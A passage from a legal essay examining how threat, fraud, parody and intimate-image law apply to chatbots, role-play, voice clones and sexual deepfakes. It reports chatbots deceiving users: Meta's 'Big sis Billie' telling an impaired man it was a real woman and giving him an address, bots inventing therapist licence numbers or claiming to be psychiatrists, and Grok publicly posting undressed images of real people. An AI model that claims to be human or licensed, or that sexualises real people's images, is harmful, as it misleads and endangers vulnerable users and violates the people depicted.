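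Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a scary letter and sends it without reading it, and the letter threatens violence. Under *Counterman*, prosecutors must prove that he was aware of a substantial risk that the letter would seem to threaten violence. His request for something scary is evidence that he was, though he may have expected the chatbot to threaten a lawsuit. If he had asked for a polite reminder, he would probably have a good defence, even if one glance at the letter would have revealed the threat. The reasonable-person test that the Court rejected would make it easier to convict him. Requiring awareness protects people who misjudge their own words, as well as people who send a machine's words without checking them.

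Someone who sets up a chatbot to talk to strangers may never read most of what it writes. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* describes a Massachusetts man accused of making a sexual chatbot that posed as a professor he was stalking. If a user asked where she lived, it could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?" If he supplied the address and built the character, a prosecutor could prove he knew the risk without showing that he had read any of its conversations.

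People also type violent statements to chatbots. In March 2026 Darren Zhou, a former financial analyst in Florida, told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that OpenAI alerted the authorities and that he received eight years' probation. If he had written only to the chatbot, he could have compared himself to Alkhabaz, who sent nothing to a victim. But according to The Daily Wire, he also wrote that he had texted the woman a threat of rape. That text would be a direct threat regardless of what he told ChatGPT.

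A 13-year-old in DeLand, Florida, had a stronger claim not to have threatened anyone. Gülen (2025), in *Student arrested for ChatGPT threat at Southwestern Middle*, reports that the student used a school device to ask ChatGPT about harming a classmate, and that monitoring software alerted the school and the police. A notice on the device that staff might read everything would help prove that the student expected an audience, but it would not make the question a statement of intent.

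## The view that the audience's understanding decides: role-play and fraud

An actor on stage picks up a telephone, says he is calling from a bank's security team, and asks for a customer's passcode. A man in a call centre says the same words to a pensioner. Both men know the claim is false, and both earn money by making it. Only the caller commits fraud, because he wants the pensioner to believe him and hand over her savings, while the theatre audience knows the actor is pretending.

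On this view, a pretence is innocent as long as the people whose money or safety depends on it know that it is a pretence. This works well for theatres and telephone scams, but less well for a joke that some readers miss, a game with valuable prizes, or a chatbot whose user has forgotten that he started a story.

### What the prosecution has to prove

The main U.S. federal offence is wire fraud, which the U.S. Code's *Fraud by wire, radio, or television* (2011) punishes with up to 20 years in prison. The main English offence is fraud by false representation, under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, which carries up to 10 years. The table lists what each offence requires and whether the actor's performance meets each requirement.

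| Element | Wire fraud (US) | False representation (England) | The actor playing a banker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lie | False pretences, representations or promises that matter to the decision | An untrue or misleading representation, which the speaker knows is or might be so | **Missing.** He makes no claim to the audience about who he is. |
| The aim | To obtain money or property | To make a gain, or to cause someone a loss or a risk of loss | Present, since he earns a wage |
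| The state of mind | Intent to defraud | Dishonesty | Missing, because he is hiding nothing |
| The means | An interstate or foreign wire, radio or television signal | Any | Present if a channel broadcasts the play across state lines |

Pretence removes the lie and the dishonesty only if both parties share it. Neither the English nor the American offence requires the victim to believe anything. The English offence is complete once the speaker makes the representation, and the American one punishes the scheme. If a retired detective recognises a scam and chats for an hour to waste the caller's time, the caller is still guilty, because he meant to deceive her and did not know she was playing along.

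English law also covers lies told only to a machine. Under section 2(5), a person can make a representation by submitting it to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". Typing a stolen card number into a shop's website counts as making a representation, and so does uploading a forged passport to a bank's automatic identity check.

A machine has no understanding for a court to examine, so the court should ask what the machine's owner agreed to. Suppose a customer tells a bank's chatbot that they are playing a game in which he is the holder of someone else's account, and the chatbot continues the game and transfers the money. Nobody entitled to give the money away had agreed to the game.

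### Lies that gain nothing and lies that cost nothing

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military. He pleaded guilty under the Stolen Valor Act, which made such false claims a crime, but kept the right to challenge the law. The Supreme Court struck it down in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

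In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, objected that the Act applied in almost any setting, including whispered conversations at home. Blackman (2012), in *Instant Analysis*, highlights Kennedy's complaint that it ignored whether anyone had lied "for the purpose of material gain". Justice Samuel Alito replied in dissent that the lies had no value and that even Alvarez's lawyer could not name any truthful speech the Act would discourage. By SCOTUSblog's count, six justices thought such lies deserved some protection and three thought they deserved none.

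In 2013 Congress passed a narrower Act, which requires an intent to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. A man can now legally tell a bar full of strangers, falsely, that he is a war hero, even if they all believe him, but he commits a crime if he says it to get money from a veterans' charity. So, at least in the United States, deceiving an audience is not enough by itself. The speaker must usually also be trying to gain something by it.

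In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court considered whether fraud requires that the victim end up poorer. Stamatios Kousisis and his painting company won two contracts in Philadelphia after promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, as federal rules required, but the business only passed invoices along for a fee. The painting was satisfactory, and the company made a gross profit of more than $20 million.

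In *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the convictions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that a person obtains money by deception even if they give something of equal value in return. Materiality, the requirement that a lie matter to the decision, keeps people from going to prison for everyday fibs. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that the Court did not choose between two versions of that test. A lie might be material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or only if it goes to the essence of the bargain.

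Justice Neil Gorsuch worried that, under the majority's ruling, a babysitter who lies about her criminal record and collects her pay commits federal fraud, even if she looks after the children very well. The parents would probably say that the lie mattered a great deal. That is a fair answer to Gorsuch, but it doesn't follow that federal prosecutors should pursue such cases.

### A parody that some readers believed

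In 2016 Anthony Novak made a Facebook page that looked like the one run by the police department in Parma, Ohio. One post advertised jobs and strongly encouraged minorities not to apply. Another announced an event where sex offenders could complete puzzles to get off the registry and become honorary police officers. The page was up for about 12 hours, and about a dozen people called the police about it. Officers arrested Novak for using a computer to disrupt police work, and he spent four days in jail before a jury acquitted him.

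Anthony Novak sued after police in Parma, Ohio, arrested him over a Facebook page that parodied their department's. In 2019, the Sixth Circuit wrote that the test for parody is how a reasonable reader would take it, not how the "most gullible person on Facebook" would. But in *Novak v. City of Parma* (2022), the same court ruled for the officers because they could reasonably have believed that they had grounds to arrest him. Novak had deleted comments that called the page fake, and he had copied the department's warning about the fake page onto it. The ruling protected the officers from paying damages but did not hold that the page was a crime. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

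The satirical newspaper *The Onion* supported Novak with a brief arguing that parody must briefly look real to be funny. That is right, and it is a good reason not to make the slowest reader the standard. Deleting the comments is harder to defend, because they would have told confused readers that the page was a parody. Still, nobody gave Novak anything. If the page had told readers to pay a fine to his bank account, it would have been a fraud on anyone who might pay, even if everyone else understood the joke.

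### When a move in a game becomes a taking

A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand misleads the other players for money, but this isn't fraud because they agreed to face bluffs when they sat down. That agreement doesn't cover marked cards. In 2012 the gambler Phil Ivey won about £7.7 million at a London casino after he and a companion, claiming to be superstitious, persuaded a croupier to turn certain cards around. He could then recognise those cards by tiny differences in the pattern on their backs. The UK Supreme Court held in 2017 that this was cheating and that the casino did not have to pay.

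Some video games permit much more than bluffing. CCP, which publishes the space game *EVE Online*, lets players swindle one another within the game. In 2009 the head of a player-run bank stole about 200 billion units of the game's currency from it and sold them for about £3,000. According to the BBC, CCP banned him for the sale, not the theft.

Techdirt's *Dutch Kids Convicted For Stealing Virtual Magic Amulet* (2008) argues that whatever a game allows should count as part of the game. That rule is reasonable for *EVE*, but the Dutch case that prompted the article is a poor example of it. Two youths beat a 13-year-old boy and threatened him with a real knife until he transferred a mask and an amulet he owned in *RuneScape*, an online fantasy game. Associated Press' *Online game theft earns real-world conviction* (2012) reports that the Dutch Supreme Court upheld one youth's theft conviction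 and ordered 144 hours of community service.

His lawyer had argued that the items were neither tangible nor material. The judges thought it did not matter that the items were virtual, because they had value inside and outside the game. The boy's possession of the items was enough, even though *RuneScape*'s publisher, Jagex, owned them. *Dutch Supreme Court 2012*, a paper on the ruling, notes two oddities: the game's designers had tried to make illegal transfers impossible, and the legal owner lost nothing. The software could not detect the knife, so it would have processed the robbery in the same way as a gift.

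England now has a similar ruling. Prosecutors say that Andrew Lakeman, a developer at Jagex, got into 68 players' accounts in 2018, took about 705 billion gold pieces and sold them for £543,123. A Crown Court judge held that nobody could steal the gold because its supply was infinite, so one player's wealth did not stop others from earning their own. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *R v Andrew Lakeman* (January 2026). The judges pointed out that each paper clip is property even though a manufacturer can make any number of identical ones. A player who spends or loses a gold piece no longer has it.

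Under Jagex's contract with players, the gold has no real-world value and is not their private property. The judges held that these terms did not decide whether it could be stolen, because the law of theft protects possession as well as legal title. A thief can, for example, steal illegal drugs from a dealer who has no enforceable right to them. The judges ruled only on whether the gold can be stolen, and left the allegations against Lakeman for a trial. Wiggin's *From loot to litigation* reports that the UK Supreme Court refused him permission to appeal.

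Not every trick in a game is theft, because theft also requires dishonesty. A swindler in *EVE* can argue that his victims chose to play a game full of swindlers. A swindler in *RuneScape* has a weaker argument. Under its terms, Jagex does not refund victims of in-game scams, but that does not give other players permission to rob them.

So a move becomes a taking when a player uses a method that the others did not agree to face and gets something that matters outside the game. The knife and the stolen passwords easily meet that test. The *EVE* banker is a closer case, because his victims had accepted betrayal by a fellow player but perhaps not by someone who wanted to turn their deposits into pounds. A prosecutor could argue that he was never really playing if he planned the sale from the start, but if he thought of selling the deposits only after he took them, it is hard to call the taking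 a crime.

### Cloned voices in family and company scams

In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell, who lives in Florida, answered a call from someone who sounded like her daughter in tears. The caller said she had hit a pregnant woman with her car. A man claiming to be a lawyer then asked for bail money, and Brightwell gave a courier $15,000 in cash before learning that her daughter was safe at work.

Companies lose more. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. He then joined a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues, and he sent the scammers about $25 million.

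The FBI's report on internet crime for 2025 counts more than 22,000 complaints that involved AI, with losses of about $893 million. Reported losses of all kinds came to nearly $21 billion. The AI figure includes schemes other than voice cloning, such as fake investments, so the share due to cloned voices is smaller. But many victims never report a scam, and some who do may not realise that AI produced the voice.

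Fraud law covers this kind of call without difficulty. In England a representation may be implied, so a caller who speaks in the daughter's voice can make a false representation without saying her name. The US federal statute expressly covers "sounds". The listener has not agreed to any pretence, and if she had, the caller would get nothing. AI makes it easier for a caller to deceive. Brightwell trusted a voice she had known for decades, as most people would have done a few years ago.

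Security firms sometimes use the same technique to test a client's staff. An employee who takes a call from a cloned chief executive may be just as convinced as the man at Arup, and may feel humiliated afterwards. But the company whose money is at risk has agreed to the test, and the caller does not intend to keep any of it. Whether an act is fraud usually depends on the agreement of whoever stands to lose the property.

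### Chatbots that claim to be human

In August 2025 Reuters described the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose mind had weakened after a stroke. He had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. It told him repeatedly that it was a real woman, invited him to visit, and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later. A notice in the chat labelled the messages as AI-generated. Reuters also found that Meta's internal rules did not prohibit its chatbots from claiming to be real people.

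If a human stranger had sent those messages to get money from him, it would have been an ordinary romance fraud. The offence is hard to apply to Meta because the chatbot obtained no money from him, and in English fraud law a gain or loss must be in money or other property. Meta earns more when people spend longer on its services, but a prosecutor would have to show that someone intended this lie to produce that income.

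A paid companion service comes closer to fraud. Suppose a company lets subscribers believe that a woman is writing to them, when a chatbot is providing the affectionate conversation they wanted. After *Kousisis*, the company can't defend itself by saying that subscribers got their money's worth. Most people would attach importance to whether the woman exists, so the lie would probably be material on either test. If the company instead advertised an AI companion and the chatbot later claimed to be human, prosecutors would struggle to show that the claim led anyone to subscribe.

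Claims to be a licensed professional raise a similar problem. In 2025, 404 Media found that therapist chatbots on Instagram, which users had built with Meta's tools, invented licence numbers when asked about their qualifications. That August, the Texas attorney general began investigating Meta and Character.AI, a company that hosts chatbots playing characters, over whether they had misled people by presenting chatbots as mental health services. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including both, to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots.

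Two California laws took effect in January 2026. One requires companion services to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The other forbids AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, alleging that a chatbot told a state investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist. The state relied on its law against practising medicine without a licence, so it did not have to prove that anyone had tried to get money from the investigator. Character.AI says its characters are fictional and that it tells users so.

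### When the user loses track of the game

Character.AI's argument has some merit, because someone who opens a chat with a character described as a psychiatrist and plays her patient has agreed to some pretence. If he then asks whether she has a licence, he may be continuing the role-play or he may really want to know. The answer "yes" fits the role-play but is false if he really wants to know, and the word alone doesn't show which he meant.

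One solution is to hold the user to the original agreement until he ends it. Adults who enjoy long, absorbing stories would prefer this, since a character who keeps stepping out of the story ruins it. But a companion chat, unlike a play, can go on for months. People who role-play with each other often put remarks from outside the story in brackets, but only a user who still knows the chat is fiction will think to do that.

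California's disclosure law instead depends on what a reasonable person would believe, much like the Sixth Circuit's test for Novak's page. That standard suits a writer who addresses thousands of strangers and cannot adjust the joke for each of them, but it suits a chatbot less well, because a chatbot answers one person at a time and can use that person's messages. A reasonable person might have read the notice above Billie's messages and concluded that Billie was a chatbot, but Wongbandue was making plans to travel to meet her. A company that keeps such messages has evidence that this particular user is misled, and under the English definition a representation is false if the person making it knows that it might be misleading. Probably nobody at the company read the chat, though, so whether anyone there knew is a separate problem.

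It would also help to consider what the user is being asked to do, and whether the statement concerns anything outside the story, as James Burger's Roblox messages did. A pretend psychiatrist can prescribe a potion to a pretend patient without misleading anyone. But if the user names the pills in his own bathroom cabinet and the psychiatrist tells him to stop taking them, he may stop whether or not he still thinks he is in a story. He may likewise act on a real address or a request for money.

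This test has false alarms. A novelist may want a fictional doctor to discuss a real drug, and a street address may only be part of the setting. But a false alarm does less harm than a missed case. The novelist loses a few seconds if the chatbot steps out of character to say it isn't a doctor, while a confused patient may stop taking medicine he needs if it doesn't.

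## The view that some images wrong the person they show

Supporters of the fourth view think a sexual deepfake wrongs the woman it shows because of what someone has done with her face and body, even if it has "fake" written across it and no viewer takes it for real. They therefore disagree that a pretence is always innocent when its audience knows it is a pretence.

Criminal law was slow to cover such pictures. In New York, a man named Carey took photos from former classmates' social media accounts, put the women's faces on pornographic videos, and posted the results with their full names, addresses and phone numbers. Mohlin (2025) recounts that New York then had no law against fake sexual images of adults. Prosecutors could use the laws on child sexual abuse material only because they found a single video of an underage victim.

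### An injury that needs no believer

Suppose a man sends his colleagues a sexual video of a woman in their office, with a caption saying he made it with AI. They all believe him, but they have still watched what looks like her having sex, and she still has to sit across from them in meetings. Telling the victim the truth would stop most frauds, because she would keep her money, but the truth does not help this woman because her colleagues have no false belief to correct.

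In a New Jersey lawsuit, a 16-year-old girl describes a similar injury. She is suing the developer of ClothOff, an app that turns pictures of clothed people into nudes, and alleges that classmates used it on Instagram photos of her at 14. According to an August 2026 article from the National Association of Attorneys General, she says she suffers lasting distress because she cannot find out how far the pictures have spread and because the company will use her image to train its system. She could have both worries even if everyone knew the pictures were fake.

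*Deepfakes at Face Value* goes further and argues that the wrong does not depend on harm. People have an interest in deciding who does what with their image, and whoever makes a sexual deepfake takes that decision away from them. Distress and lost work are additional grounds for complaint. Benn, in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, argues that the person shown can object to the making of the picture as well as its circulation. If that is right, a man who makes a deepfake of his neighbour and never shows it to anybody has wronged her, even if she never finds out.

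This view plausibly explains why people mind such images, but it is too broad to serve as a criminal law. A political cartoonist who draws a minister and a pupil who draws a rude picture of a teacher both use someone's face without permission. Goodyear (2026) identifies the injury as a loss of dignity, which explains why sexual images are worse than most others, but a cruel cartoon can also humiliate. Supporters of the view need a reason to ban the deepfake but not the cartoon.

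### Sobel's route from forgery to outrage

Sobel notes that most laws against sexual deepfakes forbid distributing realistic sexual pictures of identifiable people. As Jacob Noti-Victor explains in his review for Jotwell, these laws typically do not require an intent to deceive or harm, and a disclaimer is no defence. Legislators wrote of "digital forgeries" and "false" images, but the laws ban many pictures that deceive nobody.

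These laws resemble several existing legal wrongs but do not fully match any of them. Defamation requires a false statement presented as fact, so an honest label usually defeats the claim. Some privacy claims require someone to have revealed true information, which a deepfake does not do. The American claim of false light covers offensive publicity but also requires falsity. The right of publicity mostly concerns commercial use of a person's identity. The closest match is appropriation, the unauthorised use of someone's likeness, but courts generally require proof that the user gained an advantage from it.

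Sobel concludes that the new laws punish a particularly offensive kind of appropriation, one that is both pornographic and realistic. His distinction between recording and depicting raises a constitutional difficulty for these laws. The state can defend a ban on leaking a video of a couple in bed as protection for private facts, because the video shows something that happened. A deepfake exposes no such fact, so the state is forbidding a depiction because it is outrageous. American courts distrust laws of that kind, which Sobel compares with bans on burning the flag.

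He also argues that courts have often avoided this difficulty by treating depictions as if they were records. That is harder to do with a deepfake whose maker openly says it is fake. Sobel thinks legislatures are right to ban pornographic deepfakes, because the images do harm whether or not anyone believes them. But he thinks courts will have to decide how far a state may ban expression simply because it is outrageous.

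Noti-Victor points out an awkward comparison. Gilberto Valle's written fantasies about real women were also offensive and recorded nothing, yet American law generally does not punish such writing. Noti-Victor suggests that visual realism may do enough extra harm to justify different treatment. That seems right, since a reader has to imagine the woman in a story, while a viewer sees the woman's actual face, copied from photographs. But the case for a ban then depends on evidence about how realistic pictures affect people, which the distinction between records and depictions cannot supply.

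### "Digital forgery" and "purported" images

The main federal law is U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). It defines a digital forgery as an intimate picture of an identifiable person, made or altered by technological means, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". Publishing one of an adult online is a crime if all of these are true:

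- The person shown did not consent to publication.
- What the picture shows was "not voluntarily exposed" by that person in a public or commercial setting.
- What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the picture shows a minor. In cases involving a minor, prosecutors don't have to prove harm, but they must prove that the defendant intended to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone.

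The word "forgery" is misleading here, because a person can break this law while telling everyone the picture is fake. A defendant might argue that a prominent label is part of the picture "viewed as a whole", but the Act leaves unclear whether it is.

The second condition also fits deepfakes poorly. It comes from the parallel offence for real images, where it makes sense because someone who posed for a magazine has already made that picture public. A deepfake shows an event that never took place, so nobody can have exposed it. A court could instead read the condition as referring to the woman's body, but then an actress who had appeared nude in a film might lose her protection against fakes.

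Congress adapted one condition for forgeries. The offence for real images requires that the person shown had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone took or obtained the picture, while the offence for forgeries instead requires that the person did not consent to publication. Neither offence covers someone who makes a picture and keeps it private.

English law now covers the person shown. Section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, in force since January 2024, makes it an offence to share a photograph or film that shows "or appears to show" someone in an intimate state, if they do not consent and the sharer does not reasonably believe that they do. This includes computer-made images that look like photographs. Prosecutors need not prove harm, but the maximum sentence rises to two years if the sharer wanted to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or to obtain sexual gratification.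 Section 66E, in force since February 2026, makes it an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, even if nobody else sees it.

In the Act, a "purported" photograph is a picture that looks like a photograph of the person but is not, or not entirely, one. It need not be passed off as genuine, as a forged certificate is. Because they focus on consent, the English offences come close to the principle in *Deepfakes at Face Value*. But they would not cover an oil painting of the same scene, even though the painter ignores the sitter's wishes just as completely.

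American states differ on whether a fake must be likely to deceive people before the law applies. According to *Reframing Deepfakes* (Rothman, 2026), Pennsylvania's offence of making a forged digital likeness requires that the fake be likely to deceive a reasonable person, but California's civil law on realistic intimate images does not. If the person responsible admits that an image is fake, the victim might therefore win damages in California, while prosecutors in Pennsylvania might struggle to bring a charge under the forgery law.

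### The first cases under the new laws

In September 2026 James Strahler, the Ohio man who had sent women deepfakes and threats, became the first person sentenced under the Take It Down Act. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that he received 15 years. He had made images showing boys from his community in sex acts with their mothers and grandmothers, and posted more than 700 images of real victims and animated figures on a website devoted to child sexual abuse. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, he had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone.

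The length of Strahler's sentence shows little about the new Act, because the maximum for publishing a digital forgery of an adult is two years and he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide what counts as a digital forgery. A case against a defendant who posted one labelled deepfake of an adult and threatened nobody would be a better test.

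Federal authorities have also used the idea of digital forgery against websites, and TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) describes one such case. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A platform that removes a picture in good faith is not liable if the picture turns out to be lawful, which gives it a reason to remove pictures before checking whether they are lawful. Free speech groups have warned that people will abuse the process.

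The Act does less for a victim who wants compensation, because it gives her no express right to sue. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, explains that a 2022 federal law lets people sue over real intimate images, but that it is unsettled whether the law covers forgeries. A defendant can argue that it does not, because Congress created separate offences for real and forged images in 2025 and did not add forgeries to the 2022 law.

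Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the ban violates free speech. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) calls the law very badly drafted but says xAI deserves little sympathy. In September, Techdirt reports, a judge ruled against xAI because the company had waited almost three months to sue. That ruling does not settle whether a state may ban a tool because of the pictures people make with it.

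### Real children's faces on other bodies

Judges have more experience with morphed images of children. Federal law bans images altered to make an identifiable child appear to engage in sexually explicit conduct, even if the images can be told apart from photographs. *Ashcroft* left open whether this ban is constitutional, and the appeals courts have reached similar results for different reasons.

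In *United States v. Bach* (2005), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction over a picture that combined one boy's face with another boy's naked body. The judges called it a lasting record of an identifiable child who seemed to be engaged in sexual activity. This illustrates Sobel's complaint, because the picture did not record the boy whose face was used doing anything sexual.

John Hotaling put the faces of girls he could identify on the bodies of adult women. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), he argued that no child had taken part in anything sexual and that he had not distributed the pictures. The Second Circuit held that the First Amendment did not protect the pictures, because the girls were recognisable, some files carried their names, and the pictures put their reputations at risk.

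*Doe v. Boland* (2012) is the best precedent for the view that an image can wrong the person it shows even if it deceives nobody. Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer, served as an expert witness for people accused of possessing child pornography. He bought stock photographs of two girls, altered them to look sexual, and displayed them in court to show how hard it is to tell real images from fakes. He said openly that the pictures were fake, but the Sixth Circuit still upheld an award of $150,000 to each girl. It held that making and showing the pictures had injured the girls, and that Boland could have made his point without using real children.

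The Eighth Circuit reasoned differently in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). Anderson had put a girl's face on a picture of two adults having sex and sent it to her on Facebook. No child was abused in making the picture, so the court declined to place it in the unprotected category that *Ferber* created. It instead applied strict scrutiny and upheld the conviction, finding that the government had a compelling interest in protecting the girl from the harm such a picture does and no less restrictive way to do so.

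In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), a man had put his grandchildren's faces on pornographic pictures of adults. The Fifth Circuit noted the disagreement among courts and sided with the Second and Sixth Circuits in holding that the First Amendment does not protect such images. But for sentencing, at least, it distinguished between depicting harm and recording it. It vacated the man's sentence because a harsher penalty for sadistic images did not fit pictures made without causing any child pain.

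The choice of legal approach matters most for pictures that nobody has shared. Under *Hotaling* and *Mecham*, a picture is unprotected as soon as someone makes it. Strict scrutiny requires the government to show what harm the ban prevents, which is harder when the picture is a crude collage that its owner has kept private. Jason (2025), in *The First Amendment and Child Exploitation*, describes a 2008 decision in which New Hampshire's highest court held that the state could not punish mere possession of morphed images, because the children suffer "no demonstrable harm" while the owner keeps the images private. Jason disagrees and argues that using any real child's image for sexual gratification violates the child's dignity, however crude the picture is and whether or not the child learns of it.

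State courts have disagreed about whether their statutes cover images that put a child's face on an adult's body. An Alabama court ruled in 2010 that its state's statute did. A Florida appeals court ruled in 2011 that Florida's ban on images of "simulated" sex by a child did not, because the child had not simulated sex. Florida's legislature then changed part of the law.

AI has not changed the federal rule. The lawyer Riana Pfefferkorn concludes that the government may criminalise a generated image if it shows an actual, identifiable child. *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, describes a man who used AI to morph photos and videos of children he had access to, and who also distributed images of real abuse.

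These decisions less clearly protect adults. Courts give the state more room to protect children, and sexual pictures of adults are usually protected speech. *Anderson* is the more useful model here, because a court can apply strict scrutiny to a law about adults without creating a new category of unprotected speech. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) notes that courts applying strict scrutiny have mostly upheld laws against sharing real intimate images, because the disclosure concretely harms particular people. It adds that deepfakes are usually made from pictures people posted publicly, not ones they shared in confidence. A state defending a deepfake law would therefore have to rely on the injury the new picture causes, not on a breach of confidence.

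### Whether lies are the better target

Courts can avoid punishing speech for being outrageous by treating a deepfake as a lie about the person shown. In *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, Ross (2026) argues that many victims can already sue for defamation. A convincing deepfake tells other people that the victim posed nude or took part in pornography, which is false and tends to damage her reputation. A victim in Carey's position could have made this claim without waiting for New York to pass a statute.

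Some judges ask whether a statement *should* lower someone in the eyes of the community, as well as whether it would. Ross also warns that a judge who sees nothing shameful in posing nude might then dismiss the case to avoid endorsing a prejudice, even though the prejudice can damage the victim's reputation whatever the judge thinks of it. Ross's warning is persuasive, but the legal claim still requires a false communication, so the woman whose colleagues all know that the video is fake would probably lose.

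English privacy law may offer another route. In *Saving 'Souls'?*, Moosavian (2026) argues that the claim for misuse of private information already covers false written information, so judges should extend it to false pictures and sound. They would first have to decide how much control English law gives people over their own image.

Rothman would organise the subject around whether the person shown authorised the deepfake and whether it deceives the public into thinking it is an authentic recording. She sorts deepfakes into unauthorised, authorised, deceptively authorised and fictional ones. An actor who approves a digital copy of himself has no complaint, but the copy may still mislead viewers. An unauthorised sexual deepfake can humiliate the person even if it misleads nobody, though Rothman allows that the scale of the harm may depend on whether people are deceived.

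The two questions help to separate injuries that legislators often treat as one. They also expose a problem with laws that cover only sexual or only political deepfakes. Rothman warns that a court may strike down such a law because it addresses too little of the problem used to justify it, which is partly why California's election law failed in *Kohls*. But a broader law would restrict more speech, and Rothman accepts that the law should not bar every unauthorised deepfake, particularly one that comments on politics without fooling anyone.

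### The preacher and the parody

*Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) is the leading American authority against punishing offence alone. *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, printed a mock advertisement in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to describe drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. Small print called it a parody. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because it found that no reasonable reader would take the advertisement as fact, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress.

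The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a public figure cannot recover for the distress a publication causes unless it contains a false statement of fact, made by someone who knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. He noted that political cartoonists often intend to hurt the people they draw. He also reasoned that "outrageous" is too subjective a standard for public debate, because jurors could use it to punish views they dislike.

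Like the *Hustler* parody, a labelled deepfake of a senator in a sexual scene is sexual, cruel and openly false, and its maker might say that it mocks the senator's hypocrisy. If disgust were the only ground for punishing it, *Hustler* would be a serious obstacle. The Take It Down Act partly addresses this by exempting matters of public concern, but a court would have to decide whether the exemption covers a pornographic picture with a political message.

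The precedent is weaker for private people such as Carey's classmates, whose faces were not needed for any public debate. Even for the senator, a joke about sex differs from a realistic picture that viewers can use as pornography of a real person. The satirist could make the same point in words or a drawing, much as *Sports Illustrated* could have shown money at half size. But realism is sometimes part of a joke, and a judge who decides how much realism a satirist needs comes close to judging the satire.

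### Grok and the bikini pictures

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Many asked it to show the person in a bikini, and Grok posted the results publicly. The National Association of Attorneys General repeats an estimate that Grok generated three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 of children. A bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general urged xAI to remove the material and suspend the users responsible.

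The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made the estimate. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted, used AI to help classify them, and scaled up the results. The figure for children implies that the sample contained only about a hundred such images, so chance alone could make the figure about a fifth too high or too low. The New York Times made a more cautious estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

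The group's definition of sexualised images matters more than its sampling. It counted realistic pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, as well as pictures of sexual acts and poses. It did not check whether each image altered a real person's photograph without consent. Some of the 23,000 images of children probably fall outside the legal definition of CSAM, although the National Association of Attorneys General describes them all as CSAM. Three million is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted, but it is not a count of crimes.

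The table shows how the main offences apply when someone alters a real person's photograph and posts the result without consent.

| Version | Adult, US federal law | Adult, England | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic and undressed | A digital forgery if it shows genitals or a woman's nipples, and a crime if the other conditions are met | Sharing is an offence; so is creating, since February 2026 | The US child pornography ban applies if the picture is sexually explicit, and the Take It Down Act may cover other nudes. England bans indecent images that look like photographs. |
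| Realistic, in a bikini | Usually outside the Take It Down Act, which requires nudity or sexual conduct | Usually outside; a see-through bikini or a sexual pose may bring it within the offences | Depends on the pose and focus of the picture |
| Obvious cartoon | Outside the Act, because nobody could mistake it for a photograph | Outside the intimate-image offences | Can be a crime if obscene in the US, or if it meets England's separate test for pornographic drawings of children |

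The law had further gaps during those eleven days because the English offence of creating an intimate image of an adult was not yet in force and American platforms did not yet have to meet the 48-hour deadline. The offences of publishing and sharing were already in force in both countries.

Bikini images are the hardest case for the fourth view. If a woman posts a picture of herself in a suit and a stranger alters it to show her in a bikini, she has lost control of her image in much the same way as if he had shown her naked. But she might have worn a bikini on a public beach, and a law against putting people in swimwear would also cover a joke about a prime minister's holiday. A narrower offence could cover only pictures altered to sexualise the person, which would include many of the Grok pictures but not the holiday joke. Prosecutors would then have to prove a sexual purpose from a request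 that may have been only five words long.

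## Whether invented images of child abuse endanger real children

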